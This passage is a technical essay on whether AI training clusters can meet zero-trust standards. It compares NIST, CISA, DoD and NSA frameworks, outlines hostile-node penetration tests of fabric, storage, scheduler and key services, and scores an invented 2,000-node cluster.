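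The tenets are looser. They grant access per session, after a check made "sometime recently", so they don't require a new decision each time data moves. But an operator can't treat just anything as a session. Rose and colleagues warn against assuming that every later request is valid because the user logged in once. A training job can reasonably count as a session if its permission covers a definite list of nodes and files, but a login that gives access to the whole fabric can't.

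NIST calls the seven tenets of zero trust an ideal, which excuses an operator for falling short, but a tenet the operator hasn't met still counts as unmet. Otherwise, an operator could ignore all seven and still call the cluster zero trust.

Treating every message as a request holds clusters to a stricter standard than offices. In the HR database example, the gateway opens a channel and then passes thousands of packets without checking each one with the policy engine. Google's proxy does check every web request, but each of those is for a page, a record or some other resource. A gradient message needs no new access, because it goes to memory that a peer has already opened for that purpose. A node makes a new request when it contacts another peer, opens a file or asks for a key, and these events are rare enough to check.

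The premise that no cluster can check every message is true of the policy decision point (PDP) but not of the enforcement point. Suppose a 400-gigabit fabric port sends packets that each carry 4,096 bytes:

$$\frac{50 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes per second}}{4{,}096 \text{ bytes}} \approx 12 \text{ million packets per second}$$

That leaves about 82 nanoseconds per packet, which is too short to consult a central service but long enough for a network card or switch to compare the packet with a stored rule, as the virtual networks on Isambard-AI's fabric already do. If the PDP can replace a rule within five seconds, the hardware checks every packet against a policy that is at most five seconds out of date, which should count as recent.

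So the argument describes many existing clusters, where nothing separates the nodes once a job has started, but it doesn't show that a training cluster can't be zero trust. Most operators of these clusters could add some separation with equipment they already own.

### If any gateway qualifies

The sceptic can reasonably reply that if a session may last for weeks, a whole cluster may count as one resource, and no tenet is compulsory, then a company with a firewall and a VPN in 2005 was already zero trust. Its VPN server checked who the user was, opened a session, and let the user into one very large resource. Kindervag proposed zero trust to replace that arrangement, so a definition that includes it is too broad to rule anything out.

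Sellers have an interest in keeping "zero trust" loosely defined. Illumio, which sells network segmentation software, advertises its products as a "simple and seamless" way to apply zero trust at any level of maturity. Chase Cunningham, a well-known advocate of the model, told the storage company Hitachi Vantara that organisations that have adopted zero trust don't appear on lists of hacked companies. Nobody can check this claim without agreed criteria for adoption, and after any break-in it is easy to decide that the victim hadn't really adopted the model.

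Advice written for supercomputers can also be loose about zero trust. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Future of HPC* (2024) recommends multi-factor login, small network segments, monitoring and encryption, all of which would help. It also recommends assigning a trust level to each network zone, which fits poorly with a model that grants no trust based on location.

Haddock describes S3M, a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as complying with zero trust. Researchers and software agents use S3M to request computing resources. It checks each requester's cryptographic identity, grants the least privilege needed, and isolates users from each other. Checking identity and limiting privileges when resources are requested doesn't restrict what an intruder can do from a node they have already taken over. Isolating users might, so a tester should check the isolation first.

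NIST acknowledges the confusion. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, list the lack of a common understanding and language among the obstacles to adoption. (People in the field usually cite this guide as SP 1800-35.)

The US Defense Department (DoD) describes zero trust in more substantive terms. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy*, Les Call, who directs the department's zero-trust office, compares the model to a house with locks on the inside doors as well as the outside ones, so that a burglar can't move from room to room. DoD's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) similarly states the aim as preventing an adversary's "freedom of movement". A cluster with an open fabric clearly fails this standard, while one with strict boundaries between jobs might pass even without an access decision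 for every message.

Call's comparison does not define how big a room may be, so an operator who uses the label should state the size. For example, a customer could test an operator's claims that no job can reach another job's nodes or files, that nodes within a job trust each other, and that a withdrawn permission stops working within 30 minutes.

### Maturity models and activity lists

Most organisations that want to measure their progress use a maturity model or a checklist. CISA divides zero trust into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. The pillars contain 22 functions, not counting general capabilities such as automation, and an organisation can be at one of four stages in each: Traditional, Initial, Advanced or Optimal. For network segmentation, the Traditional stage means large segments with few restrictions inside them. At the Optimal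 stage, each application has its own small perimeter and gets only the connections it needs, when it needs them.

That wording describes an open fabric quite well, and an assessor who looked at one would have to choose Traditional. Other parts of the model are more open to interpretation. For data encryption, the Advanced stage requires encryption "to the maximum extent possible", so an operator who considers fabric encryption impractical could claim that stage with all the gradients unencrypted. This wouldn't break the rules, because CISA describes the model as a general guide and not "a strict set of requirements".

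CISA wrote the model for federal agencies, but Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker have tried to apply it to supercomputers. They asked supercomputer owners and experts how hard each stage would be to reach, in a study that Haddock summarises. They also gave a talk, announced in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Zero Trust in HPC*, on whether the model suits such machines.

Haddock reports that they concluded the top stage for identity would probably cost too much and make the machine hard to use. Automated security tools on the nodes could mistake normal work for an attack and interrupt jobs. Encrypting traffic between all processes would require expensive staff and software to manage the keys. They also expected serious delays from protecting data while programs use it, with either homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) or protected hardware environments.

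These are informed estimates of effort by people who would have to do the work, not measurements of a cluster. The last estimate also combines two very different technologies. Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for training a large model, whereas confidential computing slows training on one server only moderately.

DoD counts activities instead of assigning stages. Its list has 152 activities, 91 at the target level and 61 at an advanced level. The roadmap describes three ways to complete them: upgrading existing systems, moving to a commercial cloud, or building a private one. It includes an assessment process for all three. Its worked examples cover identity management, endpoint monitoring software, and log analysis, which are typical office problems.

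Progress by this measure has been slow. By February 2025, organisations across the department had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the zero-trust office, told MeriTalk that the department had proved both levels achievable. Both statements can be true, since a few systems may have reached a level that most haven't. Neither indicates whether a supercomputer has reached either level.

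The National Security Agency (NSA) has turned the list into instructions. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 91 target-level activities into a discovery phase with 14, Phase One with 36 and Phase Two with 41. The guidelines are for the Defense Department, its contractors and operators of national security systems, who may adapt the phases to their own environments. A private AI laboratory could also use the guidelines.

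A percentage of completed activities can hide the gaps that matter most on a cluster. The target level requires all 91 activities, three of which are implementing micro-segmentation, extending it to applications and devices, and protecting data in transit. An organisation that had completed only the other 88 would miss the target level but could still report 97% completion, even though an intruder could move freely across the fabric.

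Checklists can still catch a missing control that an attack team never thinks to look for. Government supercomputing staff use both methods. Besides the Energy Department's simulated attacks, Lee mentions RADIX, a tool that generates security checklists and records where a machine deviates from them.

| Instrument | Written for | What it measures | Experience with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's maturity model | Federal agencies | Stage reached in each function | Interviews about supercomputers |
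| DoD's activity list | Defense organisations | Activities completed | No published cluster results found |
| NSA's guidelines | Defense organisations, contractors and national security systems | Nothing directly; they explain how to complete the activities | No published cluster results found |
| NIST SP 1800-35 | Conventional business IT | Results of test scenarios | Office-style laboratory only |

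NIST's overlay, SP 800-234, is for supercomputers, but it doesn't measure zero trust.

### What NIST tested in its laboratory

SP 1800-35 comes closest to a practical test. NIST worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 example systems from commercial products, in a laboratory that imitated four companies, a branch office and a coffee shop. The work covered laptops, servers, phones and cloud services. SP 1800-35 doesn't certify any of the products, and it describes zero trust as a set of principles, not technical specifications "that can be complied with".

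The test method would transfer well to a cluster. The team placed virtual machines on every subnetwork and used software from the security company Mandiant to simulate attacks from them. The testers controlled these machines over a separate network, so they didn't have to open holes in the firewalls they were testing. For destructive attacks, the team could copy a system into an isolated area and infect the copy.

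Several scenarios have direct equivalents in a training job. In some, a user's or device's identity check fails during an open session, and the system should end it. In others, one service calls another with no person involved, or one container calls another. NIST also tested the use of stolen credentials. The first three builds left out stolen credentials and calls between services, but all the scenarios were in scope for the last 13.

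Two of the early builds also never checked the machine that held the resource, although they checked the user and the user's device both at the start of the session and during it. This weakness would matter a great deal on a cluster, because every node in a training job is both a requester and a resource. A system that checks only the requester could send gradients or weights to a compromised peer.

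Borchert and colleagues found another problem in systems with several PDPs. One might detect that a device was out of date and another that its user was behaving suspiciously, but the two typically didn't share this information. A cluster with separate decision services for jobs, the fabric, files and keys could easily have the same problem. The attestation verifier might reject a node while the storage service, which hasn't received that decision, continues to send it checkpoints.

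### Tests that start from a hostile node

An operator can test a claim that a cluster is zero trust by assuming that an intruder already controls one compute node. The operator gives a skilled team root on a node running the team's own job. A second job runs elsewhere for a different user, with a planted file in that user's directory and an encrypted checkpoint. Nothing running in the testers' node's operating system counts as protection, because the testers can turn it off.

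Each test also needs a control. Before trying a forbidden connection, the testers should make a permitted one with the same tool, so that they can attribute a later failure to the boundary rather than to a broken tool.

**Can the node read another job's data?** The testers try to connect to the second job's nodes over the fabric, first with their own settings and then after changing their partition or virtual network number. (Watson and colleagues ran similar tests but did not give the attacker root.) The testers should also try to read the planted file, and look for data that an earlier job left in GPU memory or on the local disk. The cluster passes only if all these attempts fail.

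**Impersonating a user to storage.** The testers switch to the second user's numeric ID and request the planted file. If the storage server refuses, they copy the scheduler's shared key, submit a job under that user's name, and request the file from within the job. The second attempt also tests the scheduler, since a file server may correctly serve a job that the scheduler should have rejected.

**Can the testers reach management controllers?** The testers scan the management network for other servers' controllers and try to send commands to the fabric's subnet manager. They also try to get into their own server's controller and use it to reach others. Reaching a login page counts as a failure even if the testers can't get past it, because attackers have exploited a flaw that bypassed such a login.

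The testers check whether an intruder on a node can obtain a key that nobody assigned to that node. They ask the key service for a second job's checkpoint key, then repeat the request with an old attestation report, with a report from a healthy node, and from a job submitted under a forged name. The service should refuse and log every request. An intruder may legitimately receive the key for the node's own job, so that result belongs in a separate test of confidential computing.

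To measure revocation, the operator withdraws the testers' permission without warning and times how long each kind of access lasts:

$$T = \max(t_{\text{login}},\ t_{\text{files}},\ t_{\text{fabric}},\ t_{\text{keys}},\ t_{\text{queued jobs}})$$

Testers should report the longest time, because an average would hide a connection that stays open. If logins end in ten seconds but the node can read files for another four hours, revocation takes four hours. The testers shouldn't close anything themselves. The operator should also repeat the test with the PDP disconnected, since cached permissions may then last much longer.

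Finally, the operator lists everything inside the largest implicit trust zone: the nodes, their owners, the files they can reach and the keys they hold. A network diagram isn't enough, because storage and credentials can join zones that the fabric keeps apart. Suppose switches separate eight jobs, but every node can write to one shared software directory. An intruder in one job can alter a program that the other seven load, so all eight are in the same zone.

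Testing a single node can miss a mistake that affects only a few nodes. If 20 of 2,000 nodes have the wrong settings, a tester who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Testing about 280 raises the chance to 95%. People can't attack that many nodes by hand, but a script can repeat the simpler attacks while nodes are idle between jobs.

Passing every test would still be limited evidence, because it would show only that one team, with the time and tools it had, failed to get past the cluster's controls. The tests also don't cover false gradients, stolen laptops or a dishonest administrator.

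### Scoring an invented cluster

A hypothetical company has 2,000 nodes and 16,000 GPUs, and eight teams each run a job on 250 nodes. Its login controls are excellent. Staff use hardware keys, a gateway checks their laptops and rechecks their identity during each session, and administrators' rights expire when a task is done. The company also reviews code before it runs, checks each node's firmware at startup, keeps central logs and encrypts all its drives.

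Inside the cluster, every InfiniBand port belongs to the default partition, and Lustre accepts whatever user ID a node reports. Slurm uses one shared key. Compute nodes can reach the management controllers, and the key service trusts the user name that Slurm gives it.

CISA doesn't assign points, but a manager who wants a single number might count Traditional as 0, Initial as 1, Advanced as 2 and Optimal as 3. A fair assessor could reach these scores:

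| Pillar | Functions | Points | Average | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | 11 of 12 | 2.75 | Hardware keys and temporary rights |
| Devices | 4 | 8 of 12 | 2.0 | Verified laptops and node firmware |
| Networks | 4 | 4 of 12 | 1.0 | No segmentation on the fabric |
| Applications and workloads | 5 | 11 of 15 | 2.2 | Reviewed code and controlled access |
| Data | 5 | 10 of 15 | 2.0 | Encrypted drives and good backups, but weak file permissions |
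| **Total** | **22** | **44 of 66** | **2.0** | |

The average is exactly Advanced, even though the assessor gave network segmentation the lowest possible score. An assessor who treated the cluster as one application behind a gateway might not examine the fabric and could give a higher score.

The hostile-node tests give a very different picture.

| Test | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read another job's data | Fails | The node can contact all 1,750 nodes that belong to other teams |
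| Impersonate a user to storage | Fails | Lustre accepts a false user ID |
| Reach management controllers | Fails | The nodes share a network with them |
| Obtain an unassigned key | Fails | A forged Slurm job gets another user's key |
| Revocation time | Up to 14 days | Logins end in seconds, but a job keeps its access until its time limit unless somebody cancels it |
| Largest implicit trust zone | 2,000 nodes and all eight teams' files | Nothing separates the jobs |

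The login controls work as designed but don't stop the intruder in these tests, who never logs in. The encrypted drives protect against somebody who steals a drive, but they don't stop this intruder either, because they decrypt data for any request that the file system accepts.

The problem here is the average, not the maturity model. CISA expects the pillars to progress at different speeds, and the 22 separate results show that network segmentation is rated "Traditional". The average hides this because high identity scores offset the low segmentation score, but strong identity controls can't make up for an open fabric once an intruder is inside.

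The company could fix much of this with its existing equipment. It could give each job its own partition, have the switches enforce it, and move the management controllers to a network that compute nodes can't reach. It could limit each team's nodes to that team's files with Lustre's nodemap and shared keys.

Those changes don't stop an intruder from using Slurm's shared key to get a job into another team's partition, so the company also needs signed job scripts, with both the nodes and the key service checking the signatures. Requiring a new authorisation at each checkpoint would cut the revocation time from 14 days to about 30 minutes.

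If the repairs work, the largest zone shrinks from 2,000 nodes to 250, and a hostile node can no longer reach another team's data. But the average maturity score rises only from 2.0 to 2.14, even if the assessor raises network segmentation by two stages and data access by one.

The company could then fairly describe the boundaries between its teams as zero trust, as long as it also disclosed the 250-node zones inside them. An intruder in one of those zones could still read the team's model weights or corrupt its training.
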